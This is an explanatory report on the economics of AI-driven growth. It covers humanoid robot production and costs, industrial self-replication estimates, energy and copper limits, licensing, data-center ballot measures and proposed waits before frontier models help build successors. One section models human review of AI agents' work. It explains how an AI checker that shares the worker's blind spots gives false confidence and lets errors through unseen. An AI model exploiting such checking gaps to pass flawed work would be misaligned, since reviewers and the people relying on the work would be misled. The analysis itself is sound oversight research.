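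For earlier years, companies could publish how they divided their spending among people, AI agents and experiments, and how large their experiments were compared with their leading models. Those figures would replace the assumed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. In laboratory science, it would be useful to record how long each stage of a project takes before and after a laboratory begins to use AI, including for candidates that fail.

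## Factories, robots and energy when thinking is cheap

Laboratories are a small part of the physical economy. AI workers might design a power plant in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to pour the concrete, and factories would have to make the turbines. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone might not transform growth. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

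The change could happen in three stages. At first, AI would direct people doing physical work. Later, robots would do that work, although people would still build most of the robots. Finally, robots and factories would build more robots and factories without human labor. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that last stage to bring an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in how fast industry expands.

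### AI directing human hands

As long as people do the physical work, the number of workers limits how much AI can add. If a builder spends 30 percent of the day planning, measuring and waiting for instructions, and AI takes over all of that, the builder gets about 1.4 times as much done. AI could also help people change jobs. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, but a beginner guided by an expert AI watching through a camera might do the simpler parts of the job much sooner.

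Building robots would take few of these workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factories, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These figures leave out the firms that make the parts.

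In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects investors at this stage to compete for machinery and construction workers. Binder therefore predicts that physical goods would at first become more expensive and that more people might work in factories during the boom.

### Robots that replace the hands

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, because the hardware is already good enough and lacks only a competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

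These examples show that simple hands can do a lot, but not that they can do it cheaply. As Binder says, remote control was worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present. A robot that needs three hours for a one-hour job may still be a good investment, but only if it costs little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a $100,000 robot that replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. It works about five times as many hours as one person, so it does $250,000 of work a year. Power and repairs cost $25,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in less than six months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour around the clock, which would pay for itself in six weeks.

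Both calculations depend on robots working long hours at human speed. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. If Binder's robot worked 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, it would take a year to pay for itself, even with no repair costs. If it cost $100,000, it would take more than three years.

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. For many mass-produced goods, the price falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that robots follow solar panels, whose price falls about 20 percent per doubling. They start from 100,000 humanoids ever made and let that total grow 100,000-fold, by which time factories would be making about a billion a year. That takes 16.6 doublings, since 2^16.6 is about 100,000, and

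price at the end / price at the start = 0.8^16.6 ≈ 0.025

so the price falls by 97.5 percent. The table shows what happens to a $100,000 robot at this learning rate and at a slower one.

| Increase in the total ever made | Doublings | Price if it falls 20% per doubling | Price if it falls 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | $48,000 | $70,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | $11,000 | $35,000 |
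| 100,000-fold | 16.6 | $2,500 | $17,000 |

The learning rate for solar panels may not carry over to humanoid robots. A humanoid has a motor and gears at every major joint, while a panel has no moving parts, and a robot's price can't stay below the cost of its metal and batteries for long. Learning curves also depend on sales. Production can go through its early doublings only if somebody buys the expensive early robots, which for now can do little useful work.

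### How fast industry could copy itself

How fast a self-building industry grows depends on how long its equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always building more factories. A hundred factories become 175 after two years, so the number doubles about every two and a half years.

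Binder replaces the assumed two years with data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables list the equipment each one uses. For an economy with a single product, the calculation would be

growth rate = (output − materials used up − wear) / equipment

Suppose $10 million of automated equipment makes $12 million of goods a year. Production uses $6 million of those goods as materials, and another $1 million replaces worn equipment. The remaining $5 million can become new equipment, so the stock can grow by 50 percent a year.

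With many industries, the mix matters too, because extra steel can't replace missing motors. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. In Binder's version,

x = (A + D + gK)x

where x lists the output of each industry, A the materials it uses per unit of output, D the equipment it must replace each year, K the equipment it needs and g the growth rate. The equation says that industry uses everything it makes, either to keep production going or to expand it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* solves it for 398 American industries as they operated in 2017, adding the robots and chips that would replace their workers.

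| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Machine labor costs nothing, factories keep their present hours | 1.1 years |
| Firms pay for robots and chips | 1.2 years |
| Factories also run at emergency hours | 0.9 years |
| Mining also costs more, and construction takes time | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, had also estimated about a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them.

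The economy could not reach this speed at once, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition and finds that output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. Its output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again.

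These are useful estimates of what factories could do if machines did every job, but they are less reliable as forecasts. The transition model has a planner who always puts money into the right industry, while real investors would make mistakes and wait for proof that the robots work. But Binder also assumes that technology stops improving after automation, which makes the long-run estimate too slow if AI keeps improving production methods.

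### What fruit flies show

Some living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, duckweed in less than two days and one species of bacterium in less than ten minutes. A fly has a brain, senses and limbs, so no law of physics prevents a complicated machine from reproducing in days.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts the rapid reproduction of flies as proof that fast copying is possible but calls it weak evidence about industry. Flies grow on food made by other organisms, and they build themselves at room temperature from a few common elements. A robot needs steel, magnets and computer chips, which come from separate factories that also have to multiply. To grow as fast as flies do, an industry would need a very different way of making things, and nobody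 has designed one in enough detail to estimate its speed.

Epoch AI prefers estimates that start from a particular technology. The only public example it found is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robots could double in weeks. This is better evidence than the comparison with flies, but it covers only energy, and chips and robots have much longer supply chains.

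### When physical work stays expensive

In Restrepo's model, compute eventually does all the work that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) separates thinking from physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that mathematics is easier for computers than walking across a room or picking up a cup, tasks people do without effort.

In Bara's example, an hour of thinking takes 10^14 calculations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. Each kind of work accounts for half of production. The economy has 500,000 workers and starts with 10^22 calculations a year, growing by 22 percent annually. After 11.5 years, it has enough compute to do all the thinking, and labor's share of income has fallen from 100 to 50 percent. The share stays there until year 92, when machines can do the physical work as well.

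The long wait depends on a doubtful figure for the world's yearly AI compute. Bara seems to have used an estimate of compute per second as the total for a year, which would make the figure 31.5 million times too low. The table corrects this and then changes two other assumptions, one at a time.

| Assumptions | Years until machines can do all physical work |
|---|---|
| Bara's example | 92 |
| Compute counted over the whole year | 6 |
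| Also a billion manual workers instead of 500,000 | 44 |
| Also compute growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently | 7 |

These dates illustrate how soon fast growth in compute can close even a ten-million-fold difference in cost, and they are not forecasts. Closing a difference that large takes about 23 doublings of compute, or 14 years at the recent pace of one doubling every seven months.

People would keep their half of income permanently only if machines could never do some essential physical job. In that case,

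growth of output = (1 − φ) × growth of compute + φ × growth of physical work

where φ is the weight of physical work, and physical work grows with the number of workers and their productivity. If φ is 0.5, compute grows by 30 percent a year and physical work by 2 percent, output grows by 16 percent. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical work. If the elasticity is lower, weak links hold growth down much further.

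Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might make some jobs impossible to automate. A permanent limit is hard to believe, because a human body does all of these jobs on about 100 watts. A long delay is more plausible, and it may come from factors the model omits, such as a robot's need for good hands and a long-lasting battery even with unlimited compute.

### Robots in 2026

Humanoid production is growing very fast from a tiny base. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent from a year earlier. Other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and just over 22,000, and an industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory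 push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese body put China's shipments above 40,000. Even the lowest of these figures exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 for all of 2025.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026), *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

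Humanoid robot prices have already fallen well below the $100,000 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. In June its rival UBTECH introduced a full-size companion robot from 119,800 yuan, about $18,000, according to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* (2026). AgiBot, the largest producer, took in about $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to company figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot.

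But a low price matters little if the robot can't do the job. Denain and Rivière find that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person. Anthropic's estimate that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks is consistent with these assessments.

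Sales of conventional factory robots are growing much more slowly than sales of humanoids. In 2025 the International Federation of Robotics expected the number of new industrial robots to grow about 7 percent a year, from 575,000 that year to a little over 700,000 in 2028. American installations rose 11 percent to 38,000, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). These figures are a better guide than the boom in humanoids to how much manual work robots are taking over.

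Tesla's Optimus robot shows how hard it can be to start production. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of them would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. By July 2026, the company had not disclosed any verified units from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Musk said everything in the robot is new and no supply chain for it exists.

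### From thousands of robots to millions

Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production could respond under ordinary human management if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although American companies have converted car plants in six to ten months.

Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, are the scarcest. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's yearly output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids if all of it went to them. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand soared.

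By one estimate, if demand took off at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 million to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million would be plausible. American production during the Second World War supports the idea of rapid expansion, since fighter plane output went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. But synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

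A year's robot production at the top of the plausible range would be ten million. Working around the clock at human speed, those robots would supply as many hours as 42 million full-time employees. That is less than 5 percent of the roughly 900 million people, about a quarter of the world's workers, employed in manufacturing, mining and construction. Until robots help build robots, the physical workforce would grow far more slowly than the number of AI workers.

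### Copper, power lines and electricians

Minerals seem more likely to raise costs than to stop growth. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with 0.15 percent, which would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper. But mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

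Increasing the world's energy supply a hundredfold with solar power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse envision for the more distant future, would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits. They expect better mining or substitutes to make up the shortfall, which is reasonable over many decades but hard to count on within a single decade.

Time is a harder limit than quantity. Opening a new mine often takes more than ten years. In 2025 the International Energy Agency reported that a new power line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and that waits for transformers and cables had roughly doubled in three years. Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, but gas turbines also had long waiting lists.

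Binder's estimates assume much shorter delays, averaging about six months for buildings and other structures. In his model, electricity production doubles within seven years even with a one-year delay and only 30 percent of output going to investment. He doesn't test delays as long as those for power lines. Much of the delay for power lines comes from permits and planning, so robots that build quickly would shorten only part of it.

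Robots would use far less power than data centers and metal production. Ten million robots, at about one kilowatt each, would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. People would have to build most of the new power supply, and electricians and power-line workers are scarce in the places where an AI boom would need them first.

Binder replies that automation would free workers from other jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is a good answer for the long run, but electricity limits the expansion most in the first few years, before many people could retrain to connect a transformer safely.

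### Signs that physical limits are easing

Installations of industrial robots are the simplest figure to watch. If they grow by 30 or 50 percent a year instead of 7, robots are probably taking over much more manual work. For humanoids, repeat orders from factories and warehouses would be better evidence of this than total shipments, since a laboratory may buy just one robot to study. Companies could also publish how many hours a robot works before a person has to step in, and what an hour of acceptable work costs.

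Binder's model predicts that output of machine tools and metals should rise sharply while electricity output is still growing slowly. If AI did most office work and machine-tool output still grew by only a few percent a year, either robots could not yet do physical work or investors were not building them. For energy, the most useful figures are the waiting times for transformers, turbines and grid connections, which should fall even as demand rises if factories are catching up.

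The clearest sign of a self-building industry would be a fall in the total human labor that goes into each robot, including mining the metal, making the parts and building the factory. A robot plant without workers would not show this if its suppliers still employed thousands of people. Economists could estimate the total from the input-output tables that Binder uses, but the detailed American tables come out only every five years, which is too slow to track an industry that might double in a year.

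## Rules, approval and human checking as limits

Permits can delay a power line for years, even if robots can build it quickly. Conversable Economist lists organizational and political change among the weak links that could hold back growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

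Rules that delay each new thing by a year affect growth very differently from rules that require a person to look at every piece of work.

### Inventions, products and habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate three things that move at different speeds: invention (a new language model), application (a legal research tool built on it) and adoption (law firms using the tool and changing how they work). They expect the whole process to take decades, even if AI models improve arbitrarily fast.

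The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, and then hired, trained and managed people differently.

Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but far more slowly, since each round of practice has to be safe enough for public roads. Epic, which makes medical-records software used by many hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned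 to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a clue, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Headline figures can also overstate adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Medicine has since adopted AI faster than their argument might suggest. The number of clinical AI systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years, according to City Journal. *The Deployment Has Already Happened* reports that by January 2026, two-thirds of hospitals using Epic's software had "ambient" AI tools, such as those that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. But most of the approved systems help doctors read scans. A doctor can check the AI's reading of a scan or its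 draft notes before they affect the patient, so these cases fit the claim that adoption is slow mainly where errors are hard to catch.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories around them, whereas AI workers could write new procedures, convert old records and train the staff. That should shorten the delay in offices, but it helps much less where the delay comes from waiting to see whether something goes wrong.

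### A year for a medicine, seven for a doctor

The FDA aims to decide on most new medicines within about a year of the application, or eight months for urgent ones. This review follows several years of human trials, and designing drugs faster would not shorten the trials or the review.

Unlike a delay of this kind, a shortage of reviewers could reduce the number of new medicines per year. The FDA approves about 50 novel drugs a year, and if AI produced ten times as many good candidates, the agency's staff would have to decide ten times as fast or the backlog would keep growing.

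Licensing limits the number of workers more directly. More than a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational license, compared with about one in twenty in the early 1950s. A US doctor needs four years of medical school and at least three years of supervised practice. If the law lets an AI worker write a prescription but requires a doctor to sign it, the supply of prescriptions depends on how many doctors there are and how quickly they can check each one, no matter how many AI workers a hospital runs.

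### One reviewer and many agents

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this to the whole economy. They argue that once AI work is cheap, the scarce input is people's capacity to check it. In their model,

labor on measurable tasks = people's labor + s × agents' labor

where s is the share of agents' work that people can afford to check. The rest adds nothing to output and may do hidden damage. The cost of agents falls as compute gets cheaper. The cost of checking depends on the reviewer's pay and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a startup may take years to come to light.

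Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior jobs that agents take over. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Restrepo had concluded that people wouldn't be missed once compute could do all essential work, but Catalini and colleagues reply that people would still be missed as checkers.

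Suppose each agent finishes one job an hour and 10 percent of jobs contain a serious error. A reviewer who never misses an error needs 12 minutes to check a job, so she can keep up with five agents. Adding more agents only lengthens the queue of jobs waiting for review.

She can serve more agents by checking only some of the jobs. In the table's last two rows, an AI checker reviews every job first and passes her only the suspicious ones. It catches 90 percent of the errors it can see and wrongly flags 5 percent of good jobs.

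| Method | Jobs one reviewer can handle per hour | Errors released per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| She checks every job | 5 | 0 |
| She checks one in 20 at random | 100 | 95 |
| AI checker that can see every kind of error | 37 | 10 |
| AI checker blind to half of the errors | 56 | 55 |

The AI checker in the third row makes the reviewer seven times as productive and still stops nine errors out of ten. It illustrates the natural reply to Catalini and colleagues, which is that if checking is the bottleneck, AI can do most of it.

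The last row shows the problem when the checker is a copy of the worker and shares its blind spots. This checker is worse but looks better to a manager, because it raises fewer alarms and the reviewer gets through more jobs. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence. A second checker cuts the released errors from 10 to 1 if it errs independently, but only from 55 to about 50 if it shares the first checker's blind spots.

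The company can find this out by having people check a random sample of the jobs that the AI checker passed. A sample of 200 would contain two or three errors on average with the good checker and about 12 with the bad one. Checking 200 jobs takes one reviewer a week, whether the agents do 10,000 jobs a month or ten million. The company therefore doesn't need more reviewers to measure how reliable the AI work is as the amount of it grows.

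Knowing the error rate is enough for work like sorting invoices, where a company can tolerate one mistake in a hundred, but in work like designing bridges, someone has to find each bad design before anyone builds it. Knowing the error rate also doesn't help when nobody can tell for years whether a job was done well.

Human checking probably limits a smaller part of the economy than Catalini and colleagues suggest. Their assumption that unchecked work adds nothing is too strict, since an unchecked translation that is right 95 percent of the time is worth something. Even in their model, output keeps growing if s stays constant. With equal weights on measurable tasks and the human work that goes with them, ten times as much checked agent labor raises total effective labor about threefold. Output is capped only if s falls as agents multiply, and they have no measurement of s.

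Companies can release AI work without checking it. This is profitable if someone else bears the harm, and it raises output now while the damage comes later. Whether checking limits output therefore depends partly on who has to pay for mistakes, which courts and legislatures decide.

### Forty votes out of 41

Voters can also restrict AI by refusing to allow data centers nearby. On November 3, 2026, US ballots included 41 local measures about data centers, and voters favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven other restrictions or statements of opposition. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

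Ohio had 21 of the measures. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt site can power roughly 10,000 of the newest AI chips and is small by current standards. In a poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

The votes are strong evidence of public opinion but only weak evidence that opposition will limit compute. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and a developer rejected by one town can try the next county or another country. Even a much larger loss would mostly delay growth. If opposition permanently removed a third of the world's AI computing power while the rest kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the total would return to its old level in about four months.

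State or national bans could slow the growth of computing power, which matters far more. If they cut that growth from 3.3-fold to twofold a year, after five years the world would have only a twelfth of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

All these limits slow AI as a side effect of protecting something else, such as patients or a town's water supply. Some people now want to slow AI development deliberately. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for a law. He still opposes stopping or pausing, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

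Under one principle, a company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. This would aim to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without people understanding what is happening.

In Burtsev's model of such loops, a 75-day wait would stretch the six-month rounds in the earlier example to eight and a half months and lower the ceiling on extra progress from fourfold a year to about 2.7-fold. This rough estimate overstates the slowdown, because researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime. But the wait would matter more as AI sped up. If rounds shrank to one month, adding 75 days would more than triple their length. The wait would also rule out the infinite progress in Ord's equation, because no round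 could be shorter than 75 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delay with a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later and become able to do nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland favors a wait but wants it to be longer.

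Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, and that the training delay would delay them by only two or three days, because research continues during it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström judges 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude models before AI reaches a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

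### Why a limit might not last

Competing companies and countries have reasons to avoid all of these delays. Catalini and colleagues model a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, slowing down makes a country less secure whatever the rival does. The formula leaves out accidents that would hurt both sides, which are the main reason to slow down together, but it describes the competitive pressure well. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and the 14 his company adopted to the same pressure.

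A law could remove that pressure within one country by making every company wait equally long, but removing it between countries is harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees there is a lead but thinks safety requires many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, and therefore an international agreement. Short waits also use up a lead, since waiting 90 days for each of four generations adds up to about a year.

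Slow organizations may also lose to new ones. A company founded around AI workers has no staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace, much as the first factories designed for electric motors had no steam engine to work around. Catalini and colleagues expect the smallest workable firm to shrink to one person directing a swarm of agents. This is a good reply to the electricity example, at least for work such as software or bookkeeping. But new organizations must still follow the law. A new hospital, for example, needs licensed doctors just as an old one does.

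Laws can change quickly in an emergency. Moderna asked the FDA to authorize its COVID-19 vaccine two weeks after the first trial result, and the FDA did so 18 days later. Before the pandemic, about 13,000 Medicare patients a week saw a doctor remotely. After the government relaxed its rules, the number reached nearly 1.7 million by the last week of April 2020. This speed is hard to sustain because the FDA's staff put other work aside for the vaccines and couldn't do that for every product at once.

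Emergencies can also bring new restrictions. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, US regulators approved automatic pauses in trading about five weeks later. A serious accident involving AI could lead to new restrictions on a much larger scale.

### Which delays compound

A one-year review delays each medicine by a year. If medicines improve by 10 percent a year, the medicines patients get are always one year behind the newest, but they still improve by 10 percent a year. Retraining staff and reorganizing offices have much the same effect, but the delay can last decades.

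A delay does lower the growth rate if it falls inside a loop, where each round of output pays for the next. Take the self-building factories that would double in number every year, and suppose that each new factory must also wait for a permit. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gD)

where r is the growth rate without permits and D is the wait in years.

| Wait for each permit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
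|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

Permits could greatly slow growth while they lasted. But if machines can do all the work, delay alone can't keep growth near 2 percent, since even a ten-year wait for every factory leaves it at 16 percent, many times the current rate in any rich country.

Requiring people to do part of the work could limit growth from AI workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, fast growth eventually ends if even a few percent of tasks always need people, whether the reason is technical or legal. Licensing laws and mandatory human approval are therefore the limits most likely to matter for decades, provided that they cover essential tasks and that reviewers can't comply by checking only a sample of the work. The cost of keeping such a rule would rise every year, because the output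 it blocked would keep growing. Rules that protect something voters value highly, such as a human judge in a criminal trial, might last despite the rising cost. A rule that made electricity expensive seems less likely to last, especially if a neighboring country dropped the same rule.

### What adoption data would show

Benchmarks can't show how fast people will adopt AI. Narayanan stresses in slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better guide. Suppose that share was 2 percent in August 2024, the middle of the range he and Kapoor give. If it takes 40 years to reach 50 percent, it grows by about 8 percent a year and would still have been below 2.5 percent in August 2026. If it doubles every year, it would have been 8 percent by then and would pass 50 percent in 2029.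 Two or three surveys using the same question would be enough to distinguish these paths.

That measure works less well once agents work alone, because nobody spends hours using them. Employers could then report the share of agents' work that goes out without a person checking each piece, and the error rates found in random samples. They could report both separately for work where errors do little harm and work where they do serious harm. If the unchecked share rose quickly for invoices but stayed near zero for prescriptions, even as agents' error rates for both fell below people's, the law would be the remaining limit on prescriptions.
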